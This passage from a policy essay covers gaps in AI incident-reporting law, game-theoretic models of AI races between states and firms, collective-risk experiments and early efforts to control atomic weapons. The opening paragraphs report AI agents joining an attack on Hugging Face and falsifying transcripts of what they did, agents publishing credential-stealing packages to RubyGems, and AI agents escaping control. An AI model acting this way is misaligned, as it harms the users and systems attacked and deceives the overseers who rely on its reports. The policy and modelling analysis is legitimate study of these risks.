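The Hugging Face attack is a good test. It involved roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of what they had done. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. Lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, before they added the section on general-purpose models. The definition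 covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, and lawyers appear to understand "property" as physical objects.

The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice extend the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. The model mainly responsible for the incident was also never on the European market, so the stronger legal argument for reporting was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, had also taken part. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. So legislators did build on an ordinary product-safety law, but the old definition left a gap in reporting where they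 most needed information.

California's reporting rules are narrower still. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could steal a company's most powerful model and the company would not have to report it. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's early draft would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California. The compromises that made these bills easier to pass therefore removed much of the evidence the laws might have produced.

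Even the incidents that companies report may persuade only a few people, because California exempts the reports from its public-records law and citizens will get an anonymised summary once a year from 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Inspections and subpoenas are more promising, because they don't rely on a company's own reading of what counts as an incident. The Commission's right to evaluate models and the FTC's demands for documents could reveal what companies would rather not volunteer, though both are too recent to show how much.

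California offers the best evidence so far that a government can build on a modest law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, the more modest bill, a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to draft stronger rules, and in November his administration proposed mandatory standards, independent testing, and the authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reports that four legislators have drafted bills based on these proposals, and that another order would let agencies prepare before the bills pass. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown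 authority" into law.

The earlier law, SB 53, gave officials a reporting office and definitions to amend. But Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm about catastrophic harm, after several AI agents escaped and a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI's disclosures and the researcher's warning did more to cause that alarm than any report SB 53 required. People who think governments must be persuaded first can fairly cite this, since California began to consider stopping dangerous projects only once its leaders were afraid of them. A cap on recursive self-improvement would also directly slow the leading American companies, so opponents can ask what China would do in the meantime.

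## Does fear of catastrophe change a state's best move?

China's response matters because a state's best move depends on its rival's. Game theorists have quantified this dependence in models of technology races. In some models, enough fear of catastrophe makes restraint the better choice even for a selfish government, while in others fear changes nothing or speeds up the race. The models are similar enough that comparing them usually reveals the assumption behind each result.

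### A race in which everyone knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, finishes first. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise succeeds.

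Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

All the teams know the danger, but they may still cut corners, because a little less safety brings a slightly better chance of winning. How far they go depends on how many teams there are, how much they dislike each other and what they know. If the maximum skill is 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

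| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' skill adds to the danger because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. But when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race can be safer if everyone's skill is public than if each team knows only its own.

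Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualified this result. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome. In their model, a race is more "decisive" when a small lead does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so in other races it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

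Their example is the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged more calculations and tests, but the US government did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Neither model can show whether greater fear would stop a race, because in both, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

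### When catastrophe can be worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed that limit. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition.) In their model two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. Five quantities matter:

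- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 when the rivals are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, uses a scale on which a safe victory is worth 1 and total defeat is worth 0. At *C* = 3, catastrophe is three times as far below total defeat as victory is above it.
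- Uncertainty, σ, blurs the result. When σ is close to 0, the state with the slightest edge is sure to win.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own)) × *C*] + P(lose) × [*s*(rival) × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival)) × *C*]

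The first part covers the cases in which the state wins, safely or not, and the second covers those in which its rival wins. In both, the risk of catastrophe depends on the winner's precautions, and the loser also suffers any catastrophe that occurs.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half for equal rivals. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ. Comparing payoffs then gives two thresholds for each state. Let *Q* be its chance of losing when both make the same choice. It will pause if its rival pauses when

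*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1

In the formulas, *s* is the safety level of a state that races. Depending on where the two states stand relative to these thresholds, they are in one of four "worlds":

- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.
- In Trust, both may race or both may pause, as in the assurance game.
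- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state that is behind races.

### Two equal rivals

Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds but don't work through a case, so the following numbers are a new calculation from their formulas. Suppose the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), σ is 0.1 and *s* is 0.85. Then *B* is 1.5. Each state will pause alongside its rival if *C* is at least about 1.6, and will pause alone if *C* is at least about 8.9. The payoffs to one state, when it values catastrophe at different levels, are:

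| | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| *C* = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| *C* = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

Two states at *C* = 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. Two at *C* = 10 will pause, and two at *C* = 3 can settle on either outcome. An official who thinks defeat is as bad as ruin has a *C* of 0. The government imagined earlier, which scored victory at 100, defeat at 20 and ruin at 0, has a *C* of 0.25. Both values are well below the lower threshold.

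Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C*, but each threshold depends only on a state's own *C*, so the formulas also work for governments that disagree. Suppose one government's *C* is 3 and the other's is 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would pause if its rival did, but it won't pause alone. Both therefore race, just as they would if nobody had persuaded either.

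If one government weighs catastrophe at 10 and the other at 1, the first pauses while the second races and has an 82 percent chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 percent to about 12 percent, so even fully persuading one government is not enough.

Each government also needs to know that the other is persuaded. At *C* = 2, a state will pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 48 percent at *C* = 3, 20 percent at *C* = 5 and zero at *C* = 8.9.

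The thresholds also depend on factors other than fear. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, cutting corners adds less to a state's chance of winning, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Two governments at *C* = 3 would then pause without needing to trust each other. If instead σ stays at 0.1 but both governments find second place more tolerable, so that *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

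Unequal rivals can make opposite choices even when they fear catastrophe equally. Suppose both governments are at *C* = 3, with Δ at 0.2 and σ at 0.1, which gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because its threshold for pausing alone is only about 1.4. The state that is behind is harder to persuade. Its threshold for pausing alongside the leader is about 3.6, so it races. If both were at *C* = 4, both would pause.

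*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of similar races between states, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the weaker side. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### What a pause gives up

Roussel and colleagues' most doubtful assumption is that states lose nothing by pausing. In their model, if both states pause, one still wins and its superintelligence is completely safe, so the pause is in effect a slower race with perfect precautions. A real moratorium might last for decades, or end with nobody knowing how to build the technology safely, and the states would meanwhile go without its benefits.

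A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a state that pauses builds nothing, so a state racing alone is sure to win. A government that values a mutual halt midway between victory and defeat then needs a *C* of about 2.3, instead of 1.6, to halt alongside its rival. One that considers going without the benefits of superintelligence no better than defeat needs about 5.7. No value of *C* will make a government halt alone, because halting would guarantee its rival's victory without reducing the risk.

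The threshold of 8.9 therefore exists only because a state that pauses keeps an 18 percent chance of winning with a safe system. Max Tegmark claims that a government that understood the danger would stop without an agreement. The model doesn't support this claim if stopping means leaving the technology to a rival that goes ahead regardless.

Roussel and colleagues also treat the danger as a fact that both governments know, though they acknowledge that *C* should be what each government believes, and they argue that perceptions of the risk are rising. The 15 percent chance of catastrophe is also a belief. If a government in the original model with equal rivals puts the chance at 5 percent but expects the same speed advantage from racing, its thresholds rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6.8 and 32. A government convinced that a catastrophe would be terrible may therefore still race if it thinks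 one is unlikely.

They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins, and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict. Doubt about whether anyone can build it would instead lower the value of racing, and might also make leaders less afraid.

### Two arguments that the race is an assurance game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control of it, which ruins both sides. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

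It replies that the chance of doom need not be so high. Let *V* be how good victory would be and *D* how bad doom would be, both compared with neither side building. Building alone has a negative expected value once the chance of doom exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, each side would rather hold back if the other does.

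As the post says, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. But the fear of losing still affects how much trust each side needs before it holds back, as in the earlier assurance game. For example, the chance of doom might be 15 percent, and doom ten times as bad as victory is good. If losing is as bad as victory is good, a state must then be about 57 percent sure that its rival will hold back. If losing is three times as bad, it must be about 72 percent sure.

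In this model, a state would not hold back alone unless catastrophe were certain. In a comment under the post, its author makes the same exception as Conitzer for cases where a second project adds to the danger.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about trust. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text describes this order.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

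That conclusion depends on valuing a lone race at only 2. Katzke and Futerman value it so low because it could bring war, loss of control or dictatorship at home, dangers that Rendall and colleagues also describe. Katzke and Futerman also argue that if AI could defeat another great power, as racers assume, these dangers would be worse, because a system that powerful would be just as dangerous to its maker. But a government that expected to avoid all three dangers would value a lone race at much more than 2. If it valued a lone race at more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

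### Why fear may not make a state slow down alone

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler model at RAND. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*, when AGI arrives. Let *x* be the chance that a country keeping to the baseline still comes first when its rival accelerates. Before subtracting *c*, accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). The result depends on whether this gain is larger than *c*.

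Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating then brings an extra 24. If *c* is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, both keeping to the baseline is an equilibrium, and so is both accelerating. When *c* is 30, keeping to the baseline is a country's best move only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will do the same. When *c* is 240, the country needs to be only 10 percent sure.

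But however large *c* becomes, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. One accelerating country is enough to cause the whole cost, so the other gains nothing by slowing down. Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because, in their model, a cautious state might win the race and so prevent the catastrophe.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If only one country thinks *c* is above 24, the other accelerates anyway, and the first then accelerates too. They conclude that to cooperate, countries must agree on how great the danger is and have ways to share information and verify commitments.

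### How fear could speed up the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on a race already under way. Suppose a state must choose between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so. If both are equally likely to lose control, the expected harm from catastrophe is the same either way and cancels out of the comparison, so the choice depends only on whether the prize for going first covers the cost of deployment.

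This example applies Tan's formulas to a case where deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each side 1,000, and the loser gets nothing. A state then prefers leading to following if the technology is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the technology is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of catastrophe would raise the upper figure to 512.5 without changing the lower one, so a government could fear catastrophe twice as much and still make the same choice.

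The risk of catastrophe cancels out only because somebody is bound to deploy. If neither state deployed, neither would bear the risk, but Tan leaves this possibility out of the comparison. Tan explains that the result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because countries in their analysis choose before the race begins, while in Tan's model the rival accelerates by default. So Tan's result is a warning against starting negotiations late. Fear of catastrophe would affect a state's choice only if a treaty convinced each side that the other might not deploy.

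Fear can also do harm when a state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Tan calls the resulting incentive the "saviour premium", which equals the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' perceived chances of being safe. In the same example, if a government thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the premium is 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the government would hurry to deploy first even if the technology were worth nothing. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the larger the premium. Tan finds this reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' work.

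Advocates could therefore speed up the race if they warn one government about superintelligence and also describe its rival as reckless. They would do better to argue that nobody can yet build it safely, because a government that accepts this can't justify racing on the grounds that it would build superintelligence more safely than its rival.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs without changing how much states fear catastrophe. One is to make developers liable for unsafe deployment. Another is to share the prize. If the loser were promised half the value of a safe system, neither state would have a reason to go first. Between rival powers, this works only if the loser believes the promise, and Aschenbrenner's deal with China faces the same difficulty.

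### When rivals can watch and respond

All these calculations assume that each government chooses only once, but governments can change course as they learn what their rivals are doing. Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. That threat can keep both at the baseline even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI probably won't arrive soon and that the steady returns from ordinary AI are better when both hold back. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later round to carry it out in.

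Repeating a prisoner's dilemma doesn't always encourage cooperation. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other, though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend.

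*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a race over time. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm moves ahead of safety research. A disaster may then occur at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

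They compare racing with "pacing", in which the firms advance no faster than safety research. Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by roughly 20 percent and lowers its rival's by roughly 10 percent, and that safety research moves at half that speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

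- If running ahead of safety carries a risk of disaster below 5 percent a year, permanent pacing is not stable.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above 10 percent, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

If safety research moved at 90 percent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 1 and 2 percent, because firms that give up less by waiting will wait even if they are less afraid. So a government that wanted restraint could fund safety research, which would work even if nobody became more alarmed.

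In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of catastrophe changes a firm's best move even without a treaty, for two reasons. A firm that slows down lowers the risk, provided its rival is not ahead of it, and the rival can see that it has slowed down and respond. In Tan's model, slowing down only gives the rival the lead. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if development is already far ahead of safety, the leader does better to keep racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

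Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where rivals learn of a new system only when its maker deploys it. When the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay between building a system and deploying it, and when the risk is high enough, pacing works however long the delay. In between, pacing works only if the delay is short, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A company must eventually release its models to sell them, but a military project might never release its own. Two governments could therefore need greater fear of catastrophe, or better inspection, to sustain pacing than two companies facing the same danger.

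## Does a known danger make people cooperate in experiments?

Game theorists assume that players work out their best move and make it. To test this, researchers have given groups of people money that they will lose unless together they pay enough to prevent a disaster. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind, but the game fits any danger that would hurt everyone.

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game to test whether a known danger makes people cooperate. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it held less, they ran a known risk of losing everything they had left.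 At a risk of 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target, and the others narrowly missed. At 50 percent, one group in ten reached it, and at 10 percent none did.

Milinski and colleagues concluded that one way to get people to act is to convince them that they will very probably lose a lot if they fail. The payoffs in the experiment weaken this finding as support for the persuasion-first view. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20. If nobody paid, each student could expect to keep €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. The groups facing a 10 percent risk were therefore right to ignore it, and those facing 50 percent had nothing to gain on average by paying. Cooperation clearly left students better off only at 90 percent, and half the groups facing that risk still failed.

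### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Those students could see what others had paid but could not discuss it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players negotiate and varied what the players knew about the disaster. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Each chip earned every group member 5 cents, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

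| Loss to each player | Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Between €10 and €20 | 150 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| €15 | Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Between €10 and €20 | Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when groups didn't know where the threshold lay. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose the money. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of losing it, and they all did.

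A known threshold encourages cooperation because it makes every contribution decisive. If 150 chips are needed and the group is about to buy exactly 150, a player who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. Nobody gains by cheating as long as the others keep their word, so the players are in an assurance game. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gets back 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip earns. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so each would like somebody else to buy it. The players are then in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they all know about the disaster and want to avoid it.

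Players were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the threshold, and 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had promised. When they didn't know it, they proposed higher targets for the group, but about four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. Governments that call for action on a shared danger may be doing the same, which is another reason not to treat their statements as evidence of what they will do.

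### How exact the knowledge must be

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the same researchers looked for the point at which cooperation returns. If the threshold may lie anywhere within a range of *w* chips, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*. With a loss of €15, buying another €1 chip pays for itself only if

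15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide. They tested this with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made sure of avoiding the disaster, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance. When it lay between 140 and 160, none of the ten avoided it. Five extra chips of doubt on either side were enough to end cooperation.

The formula also implies a role for persuasion that the experiments did not test. When the loss is larger, cooperation can remain stable despite more doubt about the threshold. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, buying enough chips to be safe would be a stable outcome even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. What matters is the size of the loss relative to what must be given up to prevent it. For people who think superintelligence could kill everyone, the loss may be far larger than in this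 example, but governments that expect AI to bring wealth and military power also think they would have to give up a lot to prevent it.

Agreeing that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to make governments cooperate. Two governments could both believe that some future system would escape control without knowing which training run would produce it. Each could reason that its next model probably won't be the one that escapes, and that it would get the full benefit of building it while the whole world shared the risk. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds gave players a known probability distribution. Nobody has one for loss of control, so governments are worse placed than the students, who knew the odds.

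Governments could agree on a limit, such as Miotti's limit on computing operations. But a negotiated limit doesn't have the same effect as a natural threshold, because a country that slightly exceeds it won't cause a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the treaty itself has to create a penalty, for instance through trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

### Warnings that come halfway through

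People who expect governments to rally after a frightening incident are in effect hoping that the threshold will become clearer in time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested a version of this with 240 people, mostly using Milinski's rules. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that had been given the range unexpectedly learned that it had narrowed.

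| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that collected at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 7 of 10 |

The vague warning had almost no effect, but the precise one significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game, so a group that starts badly can recover. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between seven successes and three could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that got the precise warning collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though it would have cost each player $2 more than a fair share of $120.

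An AI incident is probably more like the vague warning. Officials can learn from it that AI systems do escape, as several did in 2026, without learning how much more capable a system must be before nobody can stop it.

Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which players who faced even an uncertain threshold cooperated more than players who faced none. They also describe an experiment in which three rich players began by paying nothing while three poor players paid the maximum. Groups that could exchange pledges were much more likely to avoid the disaster, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. The United States and China might likewise gain from talking, even if they start from unequal positions.

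In another collective-risk game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages between players improved results but did not sway genuine free riders. It suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That approach is hard to apply to an AI treaty if one of the sceptics leads a superpower.

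### Adding a rival

Students playing for €40 are a poor stand-in for governments, which have armies, voters and advisers, and years in which to change their minds. A more serious problem is that a player who contributes nothing keeps a few euros but gains no power over the rest of the group. The experiments therefore leave out the advantage of winning, which realists think keeps states from cooperating even when they fear the same danger.

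Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

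Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, also didn't predict how they played.

The rules may be one reason. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them is unsafe just once, that player wins outright and collects about 110 points. The chance of losing those points is 10 percent if the maximum risk is 90 percent, and 7 percent if it is 60 percent, so the expected score is about 99 or 103. Because a small lead wins the whole prize and adds little risk, the first unsafe step looks worthwhile at either level.

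The rival's behavior seemed to matter more. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe play were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the results show associations, not causes. Still, the pattern fits the rivalry view, because people kept taking a serious risk of losing everything while their opponent did.

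Unlike the threshold games, this experiment includes a race, but it lacks their shared danger. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an unsafe winner of a real race to superintelligence might ruin the loser too.

### Officials and experts in simulated races

Tabletop exercises can combine the two, but with less control over what is being tested. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players knew the subject well and still ended up in a race, though a single session can't show how often that happens.

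RAND has run its exercises on a larger scale. Its researcher Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions over a year, covering nine crises and taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Predd and colleagues explain that in each exercise, a simulated National Security Advisor leads the players through an acute crisis for American national or economic security. This series produced the finding that players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

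Sears's theory would predict a related division, between players who saw AI as a threat to humanity and players who saw it as a threat to the nation. But either division would be hard to interpret, because the players already had opinions before the game. Someone who already distrusted China might be more inclined both to expect a decisive advantage and to recommend a hard line. To show that the belief caused the recommendation, the organisers would have to assign different briefings to players at random.

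### Race messages and risk messages

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read that America must invest heavily to avoid falling behind, some that a race could lead to faulty systems and accidents, and some that the two countries should work together for the good of all humanity. Only the warning about accidents clearly changed people's answers, by reducing support for more spending on military AI.

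This is modest evidence that a message about danger can reduce support for a race, at least among citizens. It doesn't show the effect of a race narrative alone, because even the people who read no further message had heard that a race was starting. The warning was also about accidents rather than extinction. Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey in 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot.

Later surveys in several countries show only a loose link between fear of AI and support for restraint, though they did not test messages against each other. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who thought AI was riskier more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. But the agreement of China and the United States matters most, and Chinese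 respondents preferred national rules while Americans had no clear preference.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries and found that those who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, contrary to its hypothesis. One explanation it offers is that people who call AI risky may simply think it is important. If so, a campaign that convinces people that AI is powerful, but not that its owner could lose control of it, may leave them wanting their own army to have it.

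## Why atomic weapons were not brought under international control

The best-known warning about the atomic bomb made the American government want one. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and two fellow refugees from Hungary persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) said that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port and some of the land around it, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American work. He asked Roosevelt to secure a supply of ore and find money to speed up research.

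Einstein had warned Roosevelt in a letter that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one first, so a bomb programme was the natural response. A joint limit was hardly possible anyway, since Germany had invaded Poland by the time Roosevelt received the letter in October 1939. The letter's effect was also limited. The first grant was $6,000, and the United States did not commit to the Manhattan Project until late 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

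### Warnings before Hiroshima

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr advised Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before the bomb was built. In a memorandum published by the Nuclear Museum, he warned that any advantage would be temporary and might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that he did not specify how control would be verified, what would happen to existing plants and weapons, or in what stages countries would put control into effect.

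Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly led Roosevelt to think Bohr might be a security risk. That September, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill rejected telling the world about the bomb so that it could be brought under international control. They also thought they might use it against Japan, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the secrecy mostly showed him that his allies were hiding it.

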